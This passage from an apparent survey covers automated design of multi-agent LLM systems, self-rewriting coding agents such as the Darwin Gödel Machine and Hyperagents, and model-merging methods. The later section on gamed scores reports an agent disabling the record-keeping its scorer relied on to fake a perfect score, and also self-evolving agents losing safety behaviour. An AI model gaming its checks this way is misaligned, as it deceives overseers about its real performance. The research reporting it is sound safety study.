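where $p_k$ is the team's success on the question. Teams with larger weights become more likely. Suppose two of the four teams answer correctly and the other two fail. Each successful team starts with a weight of one half, while cost can subtract at most $\lambda$, which was never above 0.01 in the experiments. Cost therefore mainly decides between teams that are about equally accurate. The results agree with this. When Zhang, Niu and colleagues removed the cost term, spending on MATH rose by about half and accuracy barely changed.

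A language model also rewrites the operators during training, including their prompts, based on how they performed. Without this rewriting, accuracy fell from 51.8 to 48.2 percent on MATH and from 92.9 to 90.2 percent on HumanEval, slightly below DyLAN, a hand-designed team that drops its least useful members. So in these two tests, learning the arrangement alone did no better than a good manual design.

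With GPT-4o-mini, the complete MaAS system averaged 83.6 percent on five math and programming benchmarks, compared with 82.3 for AFlow and 80.7 for DyLAN. The gap was wider on GAIA, a mixed set of tasks that involve web browsing and reading files, where MaAS solved 20.7 percent and AFlow 8.0. This suggests that choosing a team for each question helps most when the questions differ a lot.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues report that MaAS cost $3.38 to train on MATH and $0.42 to run on the test questions, compared with $22.50 and $1.66 for AFlow. The dollar figures for MaAS do not match its token counts. The other systems' costs match prices of 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written, but at those prices MaAS's tokens would cost about $1.89 for training and $0.71 for the test. MaAS is cheaper than AFlow either way, but by the second calculation its test cost is 43 percent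 of AFlow's rather than 25 percent.

### Models trained to write a team

Another approach trains a language model to read a question and immediately write a team of agents for it. Ye, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-GPT*, treated this as a writing task that a model can learn from examples. They collected more than 40 designs, ran them on questions with known answers and recorded which succeeded. Many designs solved the same question, which would have given the model contradictory examples, so they grouped similar questions and assigned each group the design that solved the most questions in it. A stronger model then adapted the design to each question, for example by replacing a general expert with a physicist, and they kept the new version only if it scored no worse.

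The resulting dataset contained 11,442 pairs, each with a question and a team of agents written as Python code. Training on these pairs turned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly available model, into one that designs a team for each question in a single call. On eight benchmarks, with Llama-3-70B answering the questions, its teams averaged 65.5 percent, compared with 61.6 percent for self-consistency, the best of the established designs. About half of that lead comes from GSM-Hard, a benchmark of school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers.

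The advantage shrank when other models did the answering. Ye and colleagues tested three models on the same five benchmarks, with these averages:

| Model that answers | One call (%) | Best established design (%) | MAS-GPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 57.2 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.8 | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.6 | 74.3 | 74.5 |

The designer had learned from Llama's successes and failures, so its teams may suit Llama best. Another possible reason is that better models need a team less. MAS-GPT raised the score of o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, by 13.3 points on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. This is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because the gain amounts to four problems out of 30.

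Ye and colleagues found that MAS-GPT had the best accuracy and the fewest calls of the four methods they compared, counting a call to the 32-billion-parameter designer as half a call to the larger model. The count leaves out the designer's training, which took 16 high-end graphics processors, and the thousands of trial runs that produced the training examples.

*ScoreFlow* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains a much smaller designer, with 8 billion parameters, on its own attempts. The designer writes eight workflows for each practice question, GPT-4o-mini runs them, and the scores are used to pair better workflows with worse ones. Direct preference optimisation then trains the designer to make the better workflow in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Small differences in score are often due to luck, so ScoreFlow selects pairs in proportion to the cube of the difference.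 A pair with scores of 1 and 0 is selected eight times as often as one with scores of 1 and 0.5. The scores also affect how much each example counts in training.

ScoreFlow averaged 85.3 percent on the six kinds of benchmark that AFlow used, 8.0 points above the best hand-made design. Most of the gain over AFlow's 80.6 came from learning from failures as well as successes. A designer that only imitated the winning workflows averaged 81.1, and ordinary preference optimisation raised this to 83.2. AFlow was at a disadvantage because its designer here was GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker than the Claude model used in the AFlow paper. Wang, Yang and colleagues report lower API charges for the design process than AFlow's, but these exclude ScoreFlow's designer, which ran on two local graphics processors.

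*FlowReasoner* (2025) describes a designer trained by reinforcement learning. It writes a team of agents for each question, the team tries to answer it, and the designer receives a reward that combines performance, complexity and efficiency. With rewards of this kind, the designer learns nothing from many questions because it always or never solves them. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-Aware Policy Optimization*, trained a designer on 210 mathematics questions for six passes. It always solved 90 of them and never solved 54, which left 66 whose results could distinguish better teams from worse ones. When they concentrated training on questions that the designer solved only sometimes, its accuracy on the 210 questions reached 74.3 percent, compared with 59.5 percent without this selection. Both accuracies were measured on the training questions,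 not on a held-out test.

A reward for the whole team also gives no information about which member helped. Xu and colleagues compared answer quality after each layer of MaAS's teams and found that the last layer lowered it slightly. Their own method rewards each addition to the team for how much it improves on the answer it received.

### Robots and noisy scores

Tests on text questions are easy to repeat. Scores are much less reliable when a robot has to find its way through a building, because small differences early in an attempt can change everything after it. In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether architecture search also works on such tasks. They represented four published robot agents as graphs of perception, memory, planning and action modules. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 then edited the graphs using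 Meta Agent Search, AFlow, and KDLoop, a new search method that keeps a record of confirmed and refuted ideas.

Three of the agents had a final test on new simulated episodes. The table shows the change in success rate on these episodes, in percentage points.

| Agent and task | Meta Agent Search | AFlow | KDLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapGPT, navigation | +5.1 | +6.6 | +5.6 |
| ExploreEQA, exploring to answer questions | No improved design found | +4.0 | +3.3 |
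| SmartWay, navigation | −9.0 | Excluded | +0.3 |

The gains on MapGPT are statistically significant, but those on ExploreEQA could be due to chance. The Meta Agent Search design for SmartWay gained 4.0 points on the episodes used for the search but lost 9.0 on the new ones. Most of that loss came from a step that takes three samples and votes among them, a standard way to improve text agents.

AFlow's SmartWay design gained 9.0 points during the search, but its progress tracker was connected to evaluator information that a real robot would not have. Zhou and colleagues excluded the design because this is reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. The design's success rate also had a standard deviation of 5.9 points over three passes. With that much variation between passes, it is hard to tell during a search whether a gain of a few points came from a useful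 edit or from chance.

To find out what had improved MapGPT, Zhou and colleagues added each edit to the original agent separately. AFlow and KDLoop had independently found ways to make the agent ignore small errors in measured height, and these edits alone gained 5.2 and 5.7 points, respectively. The effects of the other edits ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.3. KDLoop's version also improved success on two physical robots. These useful edits changed how the agent processed its observations, not how its model calls were arranged.

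*OptiMAS*, by Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), is designed to keep lucky results from guiding a search. It improves a single team step by step instead of branching into many candidates. Its agents can take many steps with tools and call on one another when needed, whereas many earlier workflows consist of single model calls. After each batch of training tasks, an optimiser reads the complete records and changes the team's prompts, skills, tools or connections.

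OptiMAS requires each change to be tied to a written hypothesis with a prediction that later evidence could contradict. Because a higher score might be luck, it accepts the hypothesis only if the records of later runs show the expected behaviour. It reverses changes that do harm. The optimiser receives the overall score on a validation set but not the questions or the team's work on them, which makes it harder to tailor the team to those questions.

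Cheng and colleagues tested OptiMAS on office tasks, GAIA, web research and repairs to real software, using models from the GPT-5, Qwen 3.6 and Gemini 3 families. They report that it matched or exceeded the accuracy of both hand-made teams and earlier automated methods. They note that hand-made teams are still more common in industry, because automated design becomes less stable when it can change more of the system.

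### One agent with the same budget

A team of agents calls its models many times, so beating a single call proves little. Self-consistency, in which one model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen, is a fairer comparison because it also makes several calls. It was the best hand-made design in the tests of AFlow and ScoreFlow and in the main test of MAS-GPT, so the gains over the best hand-made design in those tests are gains over self-consistency.

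Other results are less favourable to teams. In the main MAS-GPT test, six of nine established designs scored below a single call to the model. *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues, 2026) retested several systems with Gemini 2.0 Flash on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. Self-consistency averaged 67.5 percent, MaAS 67.4 and AFlow 68.4. The paper's own system, ASPEC, which keeps a team of specialists that build up memories of past questions, averaged 69.6. MaAS no longer led the hand-made designs, since one of them, DyLAN, averaged 68.0.

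These comparisons do not give both sides equal budgets. In the tests of AFlow, MaAS and ScoreFlow, the single-model baseline took a vote over five answers, however much compute the teams used. An equal-budget test would give both sides the same number of tokens per question and the same tools, such as the ability to run code. The single agent's prompt would also need as much tuning as the teams' prompts, because prompt rewriting accounts for much of MaAS's success. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which single agents tuned in this way matched workflows found by search on text tasks.

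Wang, Zhu and colleagues did give repeated sampling and scaffold search the same number of attempts, and repeated sampling performed better. However, they redesigned the scaffold of a single agent, not a team of agents.

*ABSTRAL* (Song, Yue and Pang, 2026) instead gave every attempt the same limit of 20 turns. The system designs teams of GPT-4o agents for customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, where an agent must check the rules before it changes an account. A single agent that calls the bank's tools directly can use every turn for work, but a team also uses some turns to pass messages. About 26 percent of the teams' turns, or roughly five in 20, produced a tool call, and 66 percent of the tasks reached the turn limit.

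The best team, with six agents, passed 70 percent of 40 validation tasks, compared with 50 percent for one agent in the same software. The 70 percent was the best result from 24 rounds of search, and a second search peaked at 65 percent. On 94 held-out tasks, the team passed 66 percent. The published figure for a single GPT-4o agent, without the extra software, is 59 percent on the full set of 134 tasks. With only 94 tasks, the team's score has a standard error of about 5 points, so its 7-point lead is weak evidence that the team is better. Equal numbers of turns also don't mean equal computation, because the amount of text the models read and write can vary greatly between turns.

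Song and colleagues argue that the teams did better because some tasks can be split into parts that agents handle in parallel. Their first design sent every request through a manager with four specialists, and got no higher than 55 percent because the manager became a bottleneck. The designs that reached 60 and 70 percent sent work to several specialists at once and combined the results.

Parallel work saves time, but this alone does not answer the objection about computation. Splitting a task can save computation as well, because an agent usually rereads its whole history at every step. Suppose a task takes 60 steps and each adds 500 tokens to the history. A single agent rereads

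$$500 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 59) = 885{,}000$$

tokens in total. If the task divides into six independent parts of ten steps each, six agents together reread

$$6 \times 500 \times (0 + 1 + \dots + 9) = 135{,}000$$

tokens. Discounts for text that a model has recently processed make the difference in price smaller, and coordination uses up some of the saving. If each part depends on the others, the agents have to send one another much of their histories and the advantage largely disappears. A long mathematical argument is usually of this dependent kind, whereas checking six unrelated accounts is not. The benchmarks on which AFlow, MaAS and the trained designers compete consist mostly of short, self-contained questions, which offer little work to divide.

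## Agents that rewrite their own code

The designer never improves in Meta Agent Search and AFlow, but an agent that edits its own code can become a better designer, because a version that is better at programming may also make better edits. The idea is older than large language models, and its best-known theoretical form required much stricter evidence than a good test score before accepting a change.

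### Changing only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

One part of the program deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot. The other part, the proof searcher, starts from axioms that describe the computer, the program's own initial code, the rewards, and whatever is known about the environment. The program's goal is to maximise its expected future reward,

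$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

where $t$ is the present moment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. The searcher looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that

$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching})$$

Once it has such a proof, it runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

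The right-hand side of the inequality includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. The machine therefore won't accept a small gain now if waiting for a larger one has a higher expected value. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that every rewrite is the best available choice, given the axioms and the definition of reward. The machine may change its own goal, but only if it can prove that the new goal is better by the standard of the old one.

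Some of these proofs could be short. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the total reward. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can't prove some true statements, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements. It also has to ignore any improvement whose proof would take more time or memory than it has.

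For an agent built on a language model, this practical limit excludes almost every interesting change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives a seemingly helpful tool for running tests. The tool's effect depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool that suits one setting may confuse the agent in another. Nobody has axioms from which to derive how a model with billions of weights will respond to an extra tool, so the only practical way to find out is to try it.

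### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine is also a program that rewrites itself, but it tests its changes on a benchmark instead of proving that they help. Schmidhuber had worked on a version of this idea in the 1990s. Ren and colleagues describe his success-story algorithm, which undid earlier self-modifications unless they had led to faster growth in reward.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues start with a coding agent, a short Python program built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has one tool that runs commands and another that can only view or replace whole files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, then writes a request for one general improvement. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, as it would for any other software project,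 and that copy is the child.

The child then attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and 50 more if it does well enough. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents attempt another 140. The system discards any child that doesn't run or can no longer edit code, and adds the rest to the archive, even those that score lower than their parents.

The choice of parent balances high scores against neglected agents. Agent $i$ has weight $w_i$ and becomes the parent with probability $p_i$:

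$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i-\alpha_0)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i=\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the share of tasks the agent solves and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The constants are $\lambda = 10$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$. Suppose the archive holds an agent that solves 50 percent of tasks and has four such children, and two childless agents that solve 30 and 20 percent. The three weights are 0.100, 0.119 and 0.047, which give selection probabilities of about 38, 45 and 18 percent. The strongest agent is no longer the most likely parent because the system has already tried several changes to it.

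Every agent keeps some chance of being chosen as a parent unless it solves every task, so a weak design can still have successful descendants. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored below their parents.

### What the self-editing added

SWE-bench consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot has programming exercises in six languages. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the starting agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

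The SWE-bench result comes from the same tasks that guided the search, so luck probably raised it somewhat. For comparison, the best agent from the Polyglot run solved 38.0 percent of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 percent of the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used.

The edits were ordinary software improvements. Agents became able to view selected lines of a file and replace a particular piece of text. They also began to make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation, as with teams of agents.

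Some of the gains carried over to other models. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 percent and o3-mini's from 23.0 to 33.0. The Polyglot scaffold, tested with o3-mini during the search, helped other models much less. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0 to 33.3 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6 to 36.8. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but gains of about one point are weak support.

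The researchers tested versions of the method with parts removed or changed to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores below come from the tasks used in the search.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Complete system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
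| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

When the starting agent does all the editing, the method is close to Meta Agent Search. This version achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot. A search with a fixed designer therefore produced more than half of the improvement, and letting the improved agents do the editing added the other 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

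The archive mattered more. Without it, one bad edit damages the only agent available to make the next edit. The version that always chooses the highest-scoring agent also does worse than the one that spreads its attempts across agents. It imitates SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent that, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), makes its best agent so far the editor.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Zhang, Hu and colleagues report repeated runs only for the complete system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A 10-point gap is large by that measure, but nobody knows how much the reduced versions vary between runs. Second, the budgets differed. A SWE-bench run of the complete system took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-editing or without an archive cost about $10,000 each.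 All three had 80 iterations, but 51.3 percent of the complete system's agents could edit code, compared with 32.5 percent in each of the other two. More of the complete system's agents therefore probably went on to the longer and more expensive tests. A larger budget might not have helped the version without self-editing much, since its progress slowed early.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

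The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that solves more coding tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this is not always true. For example, an edit might raise an agent's score but make its code so tangled that later edits tend to break it.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* proposes a measure called clade metaproductivity (CMP), which combines the benchmark results of an agent's descendants to indicate how much potential for improvement the agent has. A clade, in the biologist Julian Huxley's sense, is an ancestor and all its descendants.

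In a hypothetical example, agent A solves 25 of 50 tasks and agent B solves 20. Each has three descendants, which attempt the same 50 tasks. A's descendants succeed in 60 of their 150 attempts, and B's succeed in 75. A has the higher score, but B's line is more promising. The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule can't use the descendants' results directly, because $n_i$ counts an agent's working children regardless of how well they perform.

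CMP also restores a connection with Schmidhuber's theory. A Gödel machine evaluates a rewrite by everything that follows from it, including later rewrites, whereas a benchmark score measures only the current version. Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing every agent's true CMP would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine's choices. However, true CMP depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so a real search has to estimate it from the few descendants it has produced and tested, and a new agent has none.

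### Making the designer editable

Skill at coding is at least related to skill at editing code, but skill in other fields may not be. Learning to write better poems, for example, does not make an agent better at changing its own program. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a fixed, handwritten, coding-specific prompt to decide what needs improvement.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, published in March 2026 and revised in November) addresses both problems. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent can also edit itself, so the procedure for proposing changes can improve along with the task agent.

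The first hyperagent is deliberately simple. Its task agent makes one model call and returns the answer. Its meta agent has a command tool and a file editor, and is told little more than to modify any part of the code. It can also read earlier test results and see how many iterations remain. Selection works as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that the midpoint $\alpha_0$ is the average of the three best scores so far, so it rises as the archive improves. The combined system is called DGM-Hyperagents.

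Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians. In coding, DGM-Hyperagents raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4 to 26.7 percent. This gain was slightly larger than the original system's, and it started from a weaker agent. DGM-Hyperagents needed no handwritten instructions on how to improve a coding agent, but it did not surpass a system that had them.

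They then ran the method on two other tasks at the same time. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The search used a walking task, and in the final test the agent had to write a reward function that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

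| Method | Paper review, test accuracy (%) | Robot rewards, test score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 6.0 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 59.0 | 34.8 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 21.3 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 11.6 |
| Complete DGM-Hyperagents | 71.0 | 37.2 |
| Existing hand-made solution | 63.0 | 34.8 |

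The rise from 0 to 71 percent in paper review exaggerates what the system learned. The starting agent scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format. One later agent accepted 99 percent of the papers and was right 49 percent of the time, so 50 percent is a more sensible baseline than zero. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also did not control for the possibility that the model remembered some of the conferences' public decisions.

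DGM-Hyperagents and the version adapted by hand do not differ statistically significantly on either task. The experiment does support the claim that an editable meta agent can replace adapting the system to each field by hand. With a fixed meta agent, the median run never produced a usable paper reviewer.

The improvement on the robot test is easier to interpret. The default reward is based directly on the robot's height, so the robot learns to stand as tall as possible. Jumping would take it higher, but it has to crouch first, which this reward discourages. DGM-Hyperagents nearly always produced agents whose rewards made the robot jump, while the version adapted by hand often produced rewards that left it standing.

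Some of the most useful edits were to the meta agent. Without being told to, it added a program that tracked scores across generations and a file of notes for later versions. In one note, it recorded that generation 55 predicted decisions with 63 percent accuracy but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was more balanced at 61 percent. Generation 66 then accepted 94 percent of papers, and accuracy fell to 52 percent. In the next note, the agent attributed this to an overcorrection and proposed clearer grounds for rejection.

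### Testing the designer in a new field

A better task agent does not prove that the meta agent has improved, since many attempts with a mediocre designer can also find a good agent. To measure the designer separately, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues hold the meta agent $M$ fixed and let it produce up to $k$ new task agents, starting from task agent $A$. They define

$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A' \in \{A_1,\dots,A_k\}} S(A') - S(A)$$

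where $S$ is the test score. In practice, they choose the best new agent by its score on separate validation tasks.

The researchers took hyperagents from the runs on paper review and robot rewards and transferred them to a task those runs had not included, grading solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent has to match an expert's grade on a four-step scale. The researchers chose which hyperagents to transfer based on their descendants' gains, much as in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but gave less weight to gains that came many generations later.

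Each meta agent had 50 attempts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also transferred the hyperagent's two parts separately to find out which one mattered.

| Part transferred | Median gain (points) | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 to 13 |
| Task agent only | 10 | 0 to 56 |
| Meta agent only | 62 | 55 to 66 |
| Both | 63 | 54 to 63 |

This transfer test is the strongest evidence in the paper that the system had improved its ability to improve. The transferred meta agents succeeded in all five runs, even though their earlier work was unrelated to grading mathematics. Meta agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test.

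The size of the gain is hard to interpret because the starting task agent again scored zero due to its output format. A meta agent that had learned to check formats could produce a large gain just by fixing the format, and the test does not separate this from better grading. The transferred agents did reach a useful level, judging by ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people, which scored 67 percent on the same test questions.

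The transfer also seems to have sped up early progress more than it raised the final score. In longer runs, where the meta agent could keep changing, hyperagents that began from scratch reached 61 percent after 200 iterations. Those that began with transferred agents reached 64 percent, a difference that is not statistically significant. A search that started from ProofAutoGrader and a transferred meta agent raised accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 percent.

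### What stays fixed

None of these experiments let a system change everything about itself. The table compares Schmidhuber's theoretical machine with the two systems researchers have run.

| Part | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine | DGM-Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that solves tasks | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Procedure that proposes changes | Can change | Diagnosis fixed, editing code can change | Can change |
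| Standard for judging changes | Can change after a proof | Fixed | Fixed |
| Choice of parent | Not applicable | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |
| Underlying language model | Not applicable | Fixed | Fixed |

The most important limit on both systems' capability is that the model stays fixed. They improve the scaffold, but neither trains a better model to do the next round of editing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues note that an agent could in principle rewrite the program that trains its model, but they left this out because training is expensive and would make the experiment much more complex.

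Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did not let the system change its own evaluation, because an agent that can edit its own test can get a perfect score without improving. A fixed test also makes runs comparable.

In a separate experiment, the system could also edit its rule for parent selection. Starting from random choice, it repeatedly reinvented a known method that gives a bonus to options it has tried less often. The average test score across the paper review and robot reward tasks was 42.8 with random selection, 49.1 with the editable rule and 53.2 with the handwritten one. These differences are not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that the system can modify its selection rule, but not that it does so better than people.

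Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". Acceleration would require later improvements to come faster or take less computation than earlier ones. In their experiments, progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, perhaps because the tasks and tests never changed. They also measured progress per iteration without holding computation equal. Later agents may use more model calls in each iteration, so even steady gains per iteration could require increasing amounts of computation.

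### Gamed scores and lost safeguards

An agent that can rewrite its own code has more ways to exploit a flawed test. In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce how often a model reported results from tools it had never run. After two edits, one agent got a perfect score by disabling the record-keeping that the scoring program relied on. The instructions had forbidden this, and the original problem remained. The agent with the second-highest score had made real progress.

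This is reward hacking, and it happened even though the system could not see the code that checked for the fault. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that it happened more often when that code was visible, so hiding a test reduces reward hacking but does not always prevent it. The archive made the hack easy to trace because it showed which edit had produced the perfect score.

An agent can also become less safe without exploiting its test. If the score counts only solved tasks, an edit that makes the agent less likely to refuse harmful requests can survive selection. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call such unintended harmful change "misevolution". They studied agents that changed their models, memories, tools or workflows, and found problems even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents' safety training became less effective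 as they accumulated memories of past work, and others introduced security flaws when they made and reused tools. Safety tests on the first version of an agent may therefore be poor evidence about later ones.

In the main Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. They ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits and restricted network access, monitored changes to the code, and did not use the resulting agents on real software projects. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took similar precautions with DGM-Hyperagents. They also kept the final test tasks away from the agents and published the logs for others to inspect.

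These measures contain damage and leave a record, but people still have to read the record. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that self-improving systems could eventually change faster than people can audit them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest including a component that can evaluate and stop the rest of the system, and that the system cannot modify. They have not tested this.

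## Combining existing models by automated search

Model merging creates a new model by calculating its weights from those of existing models, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine and DGM-Hyperagents leave the model itself unchanged. Because merging requires no training, a search can try a thousand candidate models, though the results depend heavily on the models it starts with.

### Why averaging can work

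Researchers make specialised models by fine-tuning, which continues the training of a base model on a narrower set of examples. One copy of the base might learn mathematics and another Japanese. The simplest merge averages the two copies weight by weight:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2$$

Here $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, is the first model's share of the mix. If a weight is 0.8 in one model and 0.4 in the other, an equal mix sets it to 0.6.

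It is not obvious that this should produce a working model, because a network's output depends on its weights in a complicated way. The usual explanation, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, review, treats the loss as the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights. Fine-tuning moves a model only a short distance, so two models tuned from the same base tend to stay in the same valley, and the loss stays low on the straight line between them. Song and Zheng also give a limit on the damage from an equal mix:

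$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) \le \tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) + \tfrac{c}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $c$ limits how sharply it can curve. The last term grows with the square of the distance between the models, so doubling the distance allows four times as much added loss. Even when that term is tiny, the formula guarantees only that the merged model's loss on mathematics is no higher than about the average of its parents' losses. If one parent is bad at mathematics, the merged model may lose much of the other's advantage.

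Models trained separately from scratch usually can't be averaged, even if they have the same layout and work equally well. One reason is that the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. In a toy network, unit 1 passes on the first input, unit 2 passes on the second, and the output is unit 2 subtracted from three times unit 1. For inputs of 1 and 2, the output is 1. A second network has the same units and output weights in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. In the average of the two networks, each unit receives half of each input, for a total of 1.5, and has an output weight of $(3-1)/2 = 1$, so the output is 3 instead of 1.

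The $n$ units in a layer can be put in any of $n!$ orders without changing what the network computes, so two separately trained networks almost never have corresponding units in the same positions. Models fine-tuned from the same base do, because they start with the same units in the same places. Some methods reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. This helps, but signals inside the averaged network may still need rescaling, and neither step makes it possible to average models with different architectures.

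### Task vectors, TIES and DARE

Most merging methods work with the changes that fine-tuning made. The task vector of model $k$ is the difference between its weights and those of the base:

$$\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Task arithmetic, the simplest method of this kind, adds scaled task vectors to the base:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \lambda_k \tau_k$$

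If the factors $\lambda_k$ add up to 1, the merged model is a weighted average of the tuned models. If they add up to more than 1, the merge amplifies the changes from tuning. A negative factor subtracts what a model learned.

Task vectors can interfere with each other. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, identified two causes. A change that matters to one model gets diluted when the others barely changed that weight, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. Their method has three steps, which its name abbreviates: trim, elect sign and merge. For each weight $p$, with $\hat\tau_k$ as the trimmed task vector,

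$$\gamma^p = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_k \hat\tau_k^{\,p}\Big), \qquad \tau_m^{\,p} = \frac{1}{|A^p|}\sum_{k\in A^p}\hat\tau_k^{\,p}$$

where $\gamma^p$ is the elected sign and $A^p$ is the set of models whose change has that sign. The new model is $\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\tau_m$. The table works through an example with two models and three weights, keeping the two largest changes of each model.

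| Stage | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector of model 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.05 |
| Task vector of model 2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.05 |
| Model 1, trimmed | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Model 2, trimmed | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Elected sign | + | − | none |
| TIES result | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.15 | −0.3 | 0.05 |

Trimming sets the smallest change in each vector to zero. The election then chooses a sign for each weight by comparing the total change in each direction. For the first weight, the total is 0.6 upwards and 0.3 downwards, so the sign is positive. The merge averages only the changes with the elected sign, which gives 0.6 for the first weight and −0.3, the mean of −0.2 and −0.4, for the second. A plain average would shrink the first model's largest change to a quarter of its size.

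TIES keeps that change but drops model 2's change to the first weight. It also discards the change to the third weight, although both models made it. The method assumes that small changes don't matter. In support of this, Yadav and colleagues found that average performance hardly fell when they kept only the largest 20 percent of the changes in eleven tuned models.

DARE thins out task vectors at random. It deletes each entry with probability $p$ and enlarges the rest to compensate:

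$$\hat\tau_k = \frac{(1-m_k)\odot\tau_k}{1-p}, \qquad m_k \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

The mask $m_k$ contains a 1 for each deleted entry and a 0 for each entry kept, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With $p = 0.9$, about nine entries in ten become zero and the rest are multiplied by ten, so the expected value of each entry stays the same. With fewer nonzero entries, the vectors are less likely to have nonzero values in the same position. After DARE prepares the vectors, task arithmetic or TIES combines them.

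In tests by Yadav and colleagues, separate fine-tuned copies of the language model T5-large averaged 88.8 on their own tasks. Merging the copies into one model lowered the average to 76.9 with TIES, 73.3 with task arithmetic and 59.6 with plain averaging.

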